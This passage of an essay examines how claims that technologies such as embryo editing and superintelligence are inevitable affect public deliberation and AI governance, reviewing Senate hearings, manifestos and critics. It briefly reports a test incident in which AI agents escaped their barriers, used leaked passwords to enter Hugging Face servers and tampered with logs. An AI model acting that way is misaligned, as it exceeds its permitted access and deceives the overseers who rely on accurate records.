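Other forecasts are self-defeating because people act to prevent the outcome, as governments did after Kennedy's warning about nuclear proliferation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases and later phased them out. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering, which does not mean that the chemists were wrong.

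A public forecast can be accurate even when people react against it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that some accurate forecast exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with what they hear. For the technology that people prevent if they expect it, R might fall in a straight line from 95 to 5 per cent as belief rises from 5 to 95 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent would then be right, because people who believed it would do just enough to make the chance 50 per cent.

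Forecasts of superintelligence could help bring it about or help prevent it, since the same prediction may lead an investor to fund a laboratory and a government to propose a treaty. The wording can affect which response is more likely. Molina and Rowland described what would happen to the ozone layer if people kept releasing chlorofluorocarbons, so anyone who believed them could see what to stop. A government that believes superintelligence is coming regardless of what anyone does has no reason to try to prevent it, though it may have a strong reason to try to build it first.

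## What does the claim do to deliberation over human enhancement?

People who believe that a technology will arrive anyway tend to stop discussing whether to have it and start discussing how to live with it. The science journalist Ronald Bailey made this shift in *The Case for Enhancing People*, published in The New Atlantis in 2011, when he wrote that "whatever we think about them, enhancements are going to happen." He then argued that people who do not want enhancement should not hinder those who do, and that existing political institutions would let the enhanced and the unenhanced live together in peace.

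Bailey also argued that enhancement would be good for people. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, many bioethicists feared that in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would weaken parents' love for their children, but a later study found IVF families as well adjusted as others. This is a reasonable argument for allowing enhancement. But a reader who accepts that enhancements will happen "whatever we think" has little to decide except whether to obstruct them. *Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos*, a reply in the same journal, The New Atlantis, described part of his case as an appeal to "the progressive arc of history" and granted that fifty years of biotechnology made it plausible.

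Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as an enhancement. Bailey expected the fastest advances to come from drugs and other treatments that adjust gene activity in people already alive. Someone will very probably sell a pill that slightly improves memory, but it does not follow that someone will redesign embryos. A society could welcome the pill and ban the redesign.

A national committee that sees embryo editing as an open question can consider forbidding it, allowing it only for grave diseases, or letting parents choose traits. If its members think embryo editing is coming regardless, they will instead discuss licences, insurance and the training of doctors. *Preparing for Our Enhanced Future*, an example of such planning, considers how radical genetic enhancement would affect American state medical boards, including their approach to malpractice and doctors' continuing competence.

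Even opponents of embryo editing should want some of this planning, since a child whose parents had her edited abroad will need a doctor who knows what the clinic changed. But licences and training courses also make it easier for clinics to open, so preparing for a practice can make it more likely.

### Masters of evolution

The usual objections to genetic enhancement are that it could injure the child, that only the rich could afford it, that parents would come to treat children as products, that the money would do more good elsewhere, and that people should not redesign human nature. In *The inevitability of genetic enhancement technologies*, Robert and Baylis (2004) outlined several ethical objections and found some persuasive, but concluded that the objections would not stop people from developing and using the technologies. They attributed this to a worldview in which humans are "masters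 of the human evolutionary future".

People held this worldview long before they had the tools to act on it. *Genome Editing among Bioethics and Regulatory Practices* quotes a 1966 talk in which the biologist Robert Sinsheimer predicted that people would one day alter their own genes deliberately. "Intelligence can be applied to evolution," he said, and expected each small step to "lead inexorably to another". He thought this raised a quandary "beyond ethics", because nobody could foresee where the steps would end.

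If Robert and Baylis are right about the worldview, good objections might fail because a person who already believes that humans should direct their own evolution will treat most of them as problems to solve. Such a person will want researchers to make editing safer if it is dangerous, and governments to subsidise it if it is expensive. No experiment or subsidy can answer the objection that people should not redesign themselves, but a believer in mastery rejects it from the start.

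This argument is about culture and does not depend on any law of technology. In Bimber's terms it is a normative account, so it is not technological determinism. It would be cultural determinism if nobody could give up the worldview, but Robert and Baylis do not seem to have believed that, since they thought recognising the worldview "points to new directions for ethical thinking".

The worldview also seems too weak to make enhancement inevitable. People who regard themselves as masters of their evolution could decide to leave the human genome alone, which would be as much an exercise of mastery as changing it. Not everyone shares the worldview, either. In the Carnegie Council interview *Gene Editing, Slow Science, & Public Empowerment, with Françoise Baylis* (2019), Baylis said that indigenous communities often understand the relationship between people and nature differently, and that scientists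 seldom consult them. One Aboriginal woman had told her that her community worried less about destroying embryos in research than about what happened to the umbilical cord.

By then Baylis, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, had become less sure that the enhanced future would arrive. She said part of her wondered whether it was all science fiction. A couple would have to go through IVF and have their embryos edited and tested. Some embryos might be mosaics, in which only some cells carry the change, and a test could miss this. She doubted that many people would accept the expense and risk.

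These doubts concern whether genetic enhancement is likely. Baylis separately thought that people could reject it, or at least choose how to use it, and she had joined a call for a moratorium earlier that year. She no longer treated the ambition as a forecast, but she still took it seriously, since she said in University Affairs' *Françoise Baylis wants to help you understand genome editing* that "taking over the human evolutionary story" was at stake.

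### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, thought that many ethicists were helping to make remote futures look inevitable. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) wrote that "an imagined future overwhelms the present" when a sentence introduces a technology as merely possible and then treats it as something people must prepare for now.

Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. Nordmann did not dispute this. But some advocates drop the condition and treat anyone who doubts that research will soon defeat ageing as complicit in murder, even though the doubter may only have meant that the research will not work.

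He distinguished such futures from what he called enhancement effects. Glasses, cosmetic surgery and Viagra help people do more with bodies that remain limited, and ethicists can study them now. Unlimited lifespans and direct links between minds would remove those limits, and nobody had shown that either was more than theoretically possible.

Nordmann gave three reasons for objecting to speculation of this kind:

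- *It rests on credulity.* People take a forecast seriously because others are debating it, and neither side has asked engineers what they can actually build.
- *It uses up attention.* People have limited time for ethical questions, and debates about thought-controlled machines distract them from treatments such as deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes already alter patients' movements and moods.
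- *It may not make sense.* We can imagine playing the piano better, but Nordmann thought we had no standpoint from which to judge whether a redesigned humanity would be better overall.

The objection was aimed at critics of enhancement as much as at its supporters, because a philosopher's book warning against engineering immortal people also encourages readers to expect them.

Nordmann did not object to conditional forecasts as such. "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water" has the same grammar as the sentences he criticised, but people responded by checking whether the trend was real and asking how to slow it, not by demanding an ethics for life under water. The "if" directed their attention to present causes, and the town council in the earlier example should use a forecast about its bridge in the same way.

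Nordmann's examples have held up unevenly. He mocked the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and the workshop suggested that they might match natural speech by 2020. They did not, but in 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed women communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The workshop was too optimistic by some years, but closer than Nordmann expected. He was right that no trend led from such devices to reading thoughts. The 2023 implants detect a patient's attempts to move the muscles of speech, not her thoughts.

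Nordmann did worse on AI. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and Nordmann cited this as a case of asking people to consider the consequences of something incredible. After what AI has since done in mathematics, Bostrom's advice looks much better than Nordmann's. An ethicist who had followed Nordmann would have started thinking about advanced AI very late.

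### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientists would have no ethical guidance while they were still choosing what to develop, which is when they most need it. She also argued that avoiding speculation would rule out some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, it does not matter much whether a problem is current or speculative. Ethicists should work where they can do the most good, and a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves preparation even if it is unlikely.

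*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* makes a related argument from the history of environmental ethics, where speculation let people raise questions that would otherwise have gone unasked.

An example with invented numbers helps show where Roache and Nordmann disagree. A committee has time to study one of two problems. Studying deep-brain stimulation would certainly prevent 10 units of harm. Studying a hypothetical enhancement would prevent 1,000 units, but only if the enhancement arrives, which has a 2 per cent chance of happening. The expected benefit of studying the enhancement is therefore 20 units, so by Roache's standard the committee should study it. If the chance were below 1 per cent, the committee should study deep-brain stimulation instead.

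Suppose someone now persuades the committee that the enhancement is inevitable. The expected benefit jumps from 20 units to 1,000, and hardly any present problem can compete. This is Nordmann's shortened conditional in arithmetic form, and Roache's standard does not support it, because her argument requires an honest probability. In practice, nobody knows whether the right probability is 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent, and a vivid forecast can easily push the guess upwards.

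Roache's general rule is better, because waiting until a technology exists may leave too little time to influence it. Nordmann identified a common way of breaking that rule. Someone can apply both points by stating the probability and the conditions before discussing the consequences, and by asking who could change those conditions.

### Who chooses what technologies converge on?

Three years before his critique, Nordmann helped propose a different way of discussing the future. The European Commission had set up a group of 25 experts after the American NBIC report, and Nordmann (2004) wrote up the group's conclusions in *Converging Technologies*.

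The group defined converging technologies as ones that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". On this definition, convergence cannot happen by itself, because somebody has to supply the goal. The Americans had chosen to improve human performance. A Canadian study combined many of the same fields to improve health and the safety of food systems, and a Norwegian researcher suggested a programme for healthier salmon waters. Europeans might use the technologies to treat obesity or to help computers process human language. If the same technologies can serve such different goals, they do not determine which one a society pursues.

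| | American report (2002) | European report (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Improve human performance | Set goals through a public process, separately for each problem |
| Mind and body | Links between brains and machines, possibly new senses | Engineering "for" the mind and body, through better tools and surroundings |
| Ethical agreement | Expected to develop along with the technology | Ethical and social research to accompany the technical work from the start |
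| Military use | Included | Kept strictly separate from European development |

The row on ethical agreement matters most for deliberation. The American report predicted that widespread consensus on ethical, legal and moral issues "will be built in the process". On this view, development would produce agreement, so nobody needed to obtain it first.

The European group used a short science fiction story to counter the assumption that everyone will want an enhancement once it exists. In the story, brain implants that give access to stores of information go on sale, and demand is high. Then 5 per cent turn out not to work, another 5 per cent of users lose access within three months, and a few go mad. About half of the remaining users have to stop what they are doing and concentrate to use the implant. The product fails because a wristband that answers spoken questions has already been on sale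 for several years. The story now looks rather prescient, since phones can answer spoken questions.

The group was more deterministic than this suggests. It declared that converging technologies would shape daily life in Europe ("this much is for sure"). It also thought that European governments would have to make decisions about them, if only because the United States and Japan were already investing. The group therefore treated the technologies' arrival as settled but their purpose as open, which is close to Bostrom's position on the order of inventions. It proposed giving citizens a say in what to build, but did not invite them to decide against convergence altogether.

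The approach's influence is hard to measure. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on a later European project, the approach came to be seen as the EU's official one and inspired further research, although some Commission officials continued to promote ideas largely unconnected to it.

### Edited babies and the word "pathway"

Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child can pass the change on, has tested these arguments in practice. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, first demonstrated in 2012, made such changes far easier, and scientists soon called an international summit. In December 2015 the organisers said that nobody should proceed without both evidence of safety and effectiveness and "broad societal consensus". They made consensus a condition of development, which reversed the order in the American NBIC report.

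In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Most scientists condemned the experiment as reckless. According to Rorotoko, a website on which authors introduce their books, He Jiankui received a three-year prison sentence and a fine of three million yuan in December 2019.

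A second summit took place within days of He's announcement. Its organisers said that editing was still too risky for clinical trials, but that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards them. They asked for attention to social effects but no longer required broad societal consensus. The philosophers Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu then proposed an order for introducing edits, which BioEdge (2025) reproduces. Doctors would begin with catastrophic single-gene disorders such as Tay–Sachs disease, then address severe ones such as Huntington's, then common conditions such as diabetes, and eventually strengthen immunity and perhaps slow ageing.

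Dickenson, Hasson and Darnovsky (2020), in *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable*, objected that scientists and bioethicists were now mainly drawing up a roadmap. They thought supporters had assumed that editing would come and would probably be good once it was safe. Hasson and Darnovsky work for an organisation that campaigns against heritable editing, but their description of the change is accurate. After the International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines in 2021, Baylis described heritable editing in the title of a paper as "currently not permitted" but no longer "prohibited".

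It is harder to show that belief in inevitability caused the change. Many supporters think that preventing terrible diseases would be good. Chan (2019), in *Commentary on ‘Moral reasons to edit the human genome’*, noted that the case for a "moral imperative" to edit usually assumes that the technique will be safe, effective, affordable and available to everyone. Chan accepted that there would be good reasons to use it if all this were true, but she worried about people arguing from those conditions before anyone had met them. Nordmann's complaint is similar, but people can argue this way without believing that editing is unstoppable.

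### The moratorium and its critics

In March 2019 Baylis and 17 other specialists called for a moratorium and suggested it last five years. They included Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, and two of the three scientists Baylis regarded as CRISPR's pioneers. The third, Jennifer Doudna, preferred the word "pause". Baylis told Carnegie Council that a moratorium is by definition temporary, and that almost everyone agreed nobody should be making edited babies yet. She suspected that a small group had made the word "moratorium" controversial to control the discussion.

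She wanted the time for what she called slow science. Scientists would first ask what kind of world people want to live in, and only then whether genome editing could help create it. She also wanted the public to have real power over the decision rather than an education campaign, which usually assumes that anyone who disagrees has misunderstood.

Slowing down could also bring neglected people into the discussion. Baylis said that debates about heritable editing usually focus on risks to future children and leave out the women who would supply the eggs and carry the pregnancies. Extracting eggs is onerous, and researchers would need many of them. This is the kind of present problem that Nordmann thought speculation displaces, because the women would face their risks during the research, long before anyone could sell an enhancement.

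He Jiankui had gone ahead anyway, as opponents of bans could point out, but the next attempt failed. In 2019 the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos, first to resist HIV and then to prevent a form of inherited deafness. A World Health Organization committee on which Baylis sat recommended a response, and the organisation's head publicly asked governments not to permit such work. Russia replied that it agreed and would not approve the work. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

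Most governments already had rules on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A 2020 survey of 106 countries by Baylis and three colleagues found that 75 prohibited it, though five of these allowed exceptions, and that no country explicitly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's budget to stop the agency from considering applications for trials that would involve it.

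The language also became cautious again. The call for a pathway had seemed to settle whether anyone should use heritable editing. Five years later, in 2023, the organisers of a third summit called it "unacceptable at this time" and said that public debate was still needed to resolve that question.

### Companies enter

In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their reasons were commercial as well as ethical, since a scandal over edited babies could damage the treatment of existing patients. Those treatments, which make changes that patients do not pass on to their children, have advanced quickly. *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing* reports that British regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle-cell disease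 and a related blood disorder, in November 2023, and that American regulators followed within weeks.

The same year, new companies began to pursue what the moratorium would forbid. Manhattan Genomics said it wanted to correct disease-causing mutations in embryos. Another, Preventive, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and its investors reportedly included Sam Altman. Preventive said it would publish its results and would not try to start a pregnancy until the research justified one. It had reportedly also looked for countries with more permissive rules, such as the United Arab Emirates.

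Neither company had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. In September 2026, *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, the introduction to a set of journal articles, still said only that new tools "may have brought mankind to the cusp" of a major shift in genetic enhancement. It also described a "telos driving biotechnological development", an inbuilt purpose to alter and improve human capacities. That phrase makes biotechnology sound as if it had aims of its own, but investors had to decide to fund Preventive, and legislators can decide where the company may operate.

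This history is evidence against the claim that nothing can restrain embryo editing once the tools exist. Editing an embryo is much easier than cloning a person, and many fertility clinics have most of the necessary equipment, yet only one scientist is known to have produced edited children. The history is weaker evidence about what people will do if editing becomes safe. So far, governments have been refusing something that most experts consider dangerous. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease don't need it either, because clinics can test ordinary embryos and select unaffected ones. Testing is a much poorer substitute for editing when the goal is enhancement, since parents can select only from the genes they already have.

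Britain's approval of mitochondrial donation shows that a public can treat the use of a technology as an open question and still accept it. The procedure replaces faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, with a donor's, and a girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children. After years of consultation, Parliament voted in 2015 to allow it under licence to prevent serious disease. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births under this system in July 2025. A year later, *Nature* reported that a small number of clinics around the world were offering a similar procedure to improve patients' chances of having a baby. A determinist could fairly point out that the practice has spread beyond the purpose Parliament approved.

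How far such a practice spreads matters as much as whether it occurs. About 130 million children are born each year. If clinics in permissive countries produced 10,000 edited children a year for a century, the total would be a million, or fewer than one in ten thousand of all births. The prediction that a ban would not stop all editing would be correct, but humanity would not have taken control of its evolution. That would require hundreds of millions of parents to choose editing, generation after generation, and each generation could reconsider.

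## What does the claim do to AI governance?

Most countries that have considered the matter forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but no major AI power forbids building a superintelligence. Critics of the AI industry suspect that AI companies have convinced officials such a law would be useless. Researchers have looked for evidence in Senate hearings, manifestos and essays by chief executives. They have found many claims that the technology is unstoppable, but it is much harder to show how those claims have affected policy.

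### The genie in the Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about fifteen hours of testimony from twenty-one witnesses. Leach sorted passages into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it so that American values prevail.

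William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, stated the second belief most plainly when he said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". His reasons were that researchers have published the algorithms and that anyone can send software across the world at the press of a button. Leach then quotes Senator Cory Booker as saying that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally did not testify until September, so Booker cannot have taken the image from him.

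Dally was right about existing software, since nobody can recall a program that thousands of people have downloaded. But his point does not apply to systems that nobody has trained yet, which will need large numbers of specialised chips. His company sells these chips, and governments can track them.

Leach also finds inevitability in Sam Altman's testimony, while granting that Altman never stated it. Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that institutions have time to adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. He did not mention the option of not building it. At the same hearing, though, he proposed an agency that would license the most capable systems and could refuse or revoke a licence, which would let the government stop a company that needed one.

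Leach's main example of the belief affecting policy comes from the second hearing, in July 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, told the experts who wanted to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of that day's three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability kept Blumenthal from considering any law that would slow it down.

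Blumenthal dismissed the pause without discussing its merits. But he then compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and very few law enforcers, a lack of policy that senators could fix. In September he and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of the most advanced models. His remark about the pause is better read as a forecast that it would not happen than as a claim that nothing could restrain the technology, since he was working on other measures that might also have slowed development.

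Leach sees a contradiction in the industry's case, since its witnesses said both that AI was unstoppable and that strict regulation would stall innovation. The two claims are compatible if American rules would only move development abroad, and Dally did speak of "preserving the U.S. lead". But the objection to regulation is then that the United States might lose its lead. Senators can weigh that loss against the dangers of going ahead, but they are less likely to if they think AI is coming regardless.

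Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI but not the technology itself. A legislature that adopted this principle would never vote on whether a company may build a superintelligence, because building one is not a use of AI. Montgomery argued that this approach would protect innovation, so a senator could accept her argument without believing that any technology was inevitable.

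Leach gives representative quotations but no counts, so readers cannot tell how often witnesses called AI unstoppable or how often others disagreed. The description of the participants as overwhelmingly from industry is also doubtful. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, but lists 21 witnesses in an appendix and classes only eight of them simply as technology industry. Another five have current or past ties to the industry, but they include Bengio and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns.

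### Three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. For those who warn of extinction, it uses *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute. For the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, it uses *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen. For those who concentrate on the harm AI already does to marginalised people, it uses the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The paper examines what future each text describes, who would gain and lose, what part science plays, and how much people can still change.

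| Text | Expected future | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | AI disempowers or kills everyone unless governments intervene | Create an international "off switch" and halt development |
| Andreessen | Technology and free markets bring abundance unless regulators obstruct them | Let entrepreneurs build |
| DAIR | AI entrenches inequality unless communities resist | Give those communities power over research, including the power to refuse a system |

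Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps are determinist, because each regards the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. By the definitions used here, that exception makes the camps' forecasts conditional. Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's text explicitly fatalistic, but MIRI is campaigning for a worldwide halt, which would be pointless if nothing could stop AI. Andreessen treats regulators as enemies of progress, so he must think they can obstruct it. He is confident mainly about what technology does for people once they have it, which is a claim about social shaping in Dafoe's sense.

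Each of the three camps tends to recognise only one remedy. A minister who listened only to MIRI might think the only choice was between a global halt and extinction, and never hear about liability law. This tendency could narrow a debate even if nobody in it had claimed that anything was inevitable.

Oldenburg and Papyshev extend the charge of determinism to governments, with less success. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and they see "a subtle determinism" in the assumption that officials can identify risks beforehand. By that standard, a speed limit would also be deterministic. Their criticism of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for oversight, is stronger. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, as Kaplan reported. The order's threshold was wrong, but officials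 can revise such thresholds.

They also cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, although they differed over what to do with it. The study is better evidence that the language has reached policy, because governments wrote the documents. But the documents were about AI in general, and a government can believe that its hospitals and factories will use AI regardless of policy and still think it could refuse a superintelligence.

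As an alternative, Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend "pragmatic" governance. Officials would record the harm that AI systems actually cause, compensate the victims, try out rules on a small scale and keep revising them. This approach is attractive for harms that recur, such as a hiring program that rejects qualified applicants. It suits superintelligence less well, because people can learn from a disaster only if they survive it. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but concede that the comparison may not hold.

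Their example of quick, adaptable government is South Korea's response to COVID-19, which owed a good deal to laws passed after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. South Korea learned from experience, but it also prepared for a future pandemic.

### Two chief executives describe the future

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examined how companies themselves write about the future. The study is a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long, and a far longer one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

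- *Self-exemption.* The writer distances himself from hype and then makes sweeping predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, but goes on to forecast a doubling of the human lifespan.
- *Naturalisation.* The writer presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman places an Intelligence Age after the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age.
- *Qualified acknowledgement.* The writer admits a risk and at once explains why it should not change the plan.
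- *Implicit indispensability.* The writer describes a future that people can reach only through companies like his, and leaves out investors, revenue and competitors.

Barkett's most telling example of naturalisation is Altman's summary of the research behind AI, "deep learning worked". Whether the method would work did not depend on human choice, but people chose to spend billions of dollars on it, and the summary leaves that decision out.

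Other passages fit the thesis less well. Altman wrote that the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with "compute, energy, and human will". Barkett focuses on the word "path", which suggests a destination that already exists, but the passage also mentions human will, which people can withhold. Amodei wrote that basic moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". He was disclaiming inevitability, and he was writing about political values, not AI.

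Barkett argues that the essays' similarity must come partly from the position the two companies share, because they are rivals with different cultures. But the companies are less independent than this suggests, since Amodei was a senior executive at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may also have contributed, and that the study has no evidence about how readers responded.

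Its two remedies do not depend on that evidence. Barkett wants public forums where participants explicitly describe upcoming decisions as decisions. Companies would also have to take part as commercial actors with their own interests, on the same footing as everyone else. Barkett does not design such a forum, and admits that this would be hard when even developers are unsure what their next system will be able to do.

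A legislative committee could begin with fairly simple questions that witnesses could answer without predicting the future of civilisation. It could ask a company how large a training run it plans for next year, who inside or outside the company could cancel it, and how much revenue the company would lose if the run were cancelled.

### Options, responsibility and authority

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, makes the critics' case most fully. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which people repeat a speculative forecast until it sounds like destiny. He thinks this damages democratic government in several ways.

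The claim removes options from discussion. People who accept that AGI is inevitable "stop asking whether it should be built". O'Sullivan's example is alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Treating alignment as the central problem assumes that superhuman systems will exist and that the difficulty is technical. This is a reasonable worry about official bodies, since a committee appointed to study alignment is unlikely to recommend that the systems not be built. The worry applies less to researchers. MIRI worked on alignment for years, then decided the problem was so far from a solution that governments should halt development.

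The claim also obscures who is responsible, because "AGI is coming" doesn't mention the people building it. O'Sullivan writes that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, objects to similar language about a recent security incident. During a test, AI agents got past the barriers around them, used leaked passwords to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with the logs. Reports described "rogue" agents and a "breakout", as though the software were responsible.

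Such words may accurately describe what happened, if nobody had told the agents to do it, but they do not settle who is responsible. If a dog slips its lead and bites a child, its owner cannot escape blame by pointing out that the dog acted alone.

O'Sullivan's most serious charge is that authority passes to the people building the technology. They usually argue that superintelligence is coming, so somebody will build it. It would be better, they say, if careful people did, and they are careful, so the public should give them money and not get in their way. Inevitability supports only the claim that somebody will build it. The builders would still need to show that they are careful, and even careful builders might need supervision.

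O'Sullivan illustrates the shift in authority with OpenAI's board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 because it doubted his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan infers that the affair "was never about saving humanity; it was about profit", but outsiders can't know the motives of hundreds of employees. The episode does show that a board with the formal power to stop a company's leader may be unable to use it if the staff can carry on the same work elsewhere.

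In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to transhumanism and the other overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym "TESCREAL". They argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that people in them concentrate power while using the language of safety and benefit to humanity "to evade accountability". Introducing the paper on its website, DAIR complains of chief executives "telling us that it will come".

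Transhumanism and eugenics are historically connected. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But this history does not show whether transhumanist forecasts are correct, and many present-day transhumanists reject any state control over who has children. Gebru and Torres make a stronger argument about safety testing. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task, such as reading X-rays, and write safety procedures for it because they know what it is supposed to do, but they cannot do this for a system meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build tools for defined tasks, which assumes that people can choose what to build.

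Several of these critics also doubt that the technology is very capable. Leach writes that AI models copy and do not learn, and O'Sullivan compares theories of superintelligence to medieval theology. AI's recent solutions to famous mathematical problems make these doubts hard to maintain, but the critics' argument about choice does not depend on them. If superintelligence were impossible, it would hardly matter who had the authority to build it, but rapid progress makes that question urgent.

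### Did the talk cause the policy?

None of these studies can show that talk of inevitability caused a government to do anything. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this, saying they do not know whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other channel. Leach shows that witnesses and senators said similar things, but the senators might already have held those views. The United States could also have weak AI laws because companies spent heavily on lobbying, Congress was divided, or legislators wanted the economic benefits. For example, a senator who expected AI to cure cancer would have had a reason to vote against a pause even if he thought it would work.

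Blumenthal kept proposing controls on AI development after hearing that it was unstoppable. The licensing framework came after the first two hearings, and in 2025 he and Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for government testing before release. If the claim had persuaded him to give up on control, his proposals should have become weaker over time. One senator's record cannot settle the matter, but it counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument.

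O'Sullivan's evidence is mixed. He says political energy has focused on speculative future systems, and cites Biden's order, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. But President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared, and his replacement order aimed to keep American leadership in AI. This is poor evidence that fear of superintelligence had captured American policy, though it may reflect a belief that AI is inevitable.

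Researchers could gather better evidence. Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest interviewing the people involved. Researchers could also compare successive drafts of a bill to see whether an option disappeared after a particular meeting, and ask the drafters why. In an experiment, half of a group of legislative staff could read that superintelligence is inevitable and half that it is likely under present policy. Each half would then list the responses it thought worth considering. If the first half listed fewer ways of preventing superintelligence, the critics would have causal evidence, which they now lack.

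### A warning that led to a call for prohibition

Warnings about superintelligence have also led people to demand that nobody build it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

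The organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing set very similar conditions for edited babies, requiring evidence of safety and "broad societal consensus". In both cases the people closest to a technology asked for public agreement before anyone went ahead. By O'Sullivan's account, warnings of catastrophe turn the builders into humanity's guardians and make public deliberation look like a luxury. But the signatories concluded from the same warnings that the decision should be taken away from the builders.

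A critic could answer that the statement has had little effect, since no major AI power has enacted a ban in the fourteen months after it. The statement is evidence of what people can conclude from a frightening forecast, not of how much influence they have. It shows that such a forecast need not end discussion. Whether it does depends much more on whether the forecaster adds that nobody can do anything about it.

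### Preparing without giving up

Officials can plan for superintelligence without accepting that it is inevitable. If a government thought there was a 60 per cent chance of superintelligence within ten years under present policy, it would be reckless not to plan for it, even while trying to negotiate a ban, just as a town that is strengthening its dam should still have an evacuation route.

Preparing for superintelligence can make it more likely, though as with embryo editing, this depends on the kind of preparation. A government that subsidises data centres and exempts developers from liability brings superintelligence closer. It can instead train inspectors, keep a register of large computing facilities and require companies to report dangerous incidents, which does not bring superintelligence closer and will make a ban easier to enforce if the government later wants one.

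O'Sullivan objects to rules about future systems, such as the requirement in Biden's order that companies tell the government about their largest training runs. He regards such rules as a distraction from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers, and officials do have limited time. But he also suggests that developers should have to demonstrate safety before deployment, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Governments could not enforce either measure without knowing who was training what.

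### November 2026

Three events in November 2026 test the views of both the critics and their opponents. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

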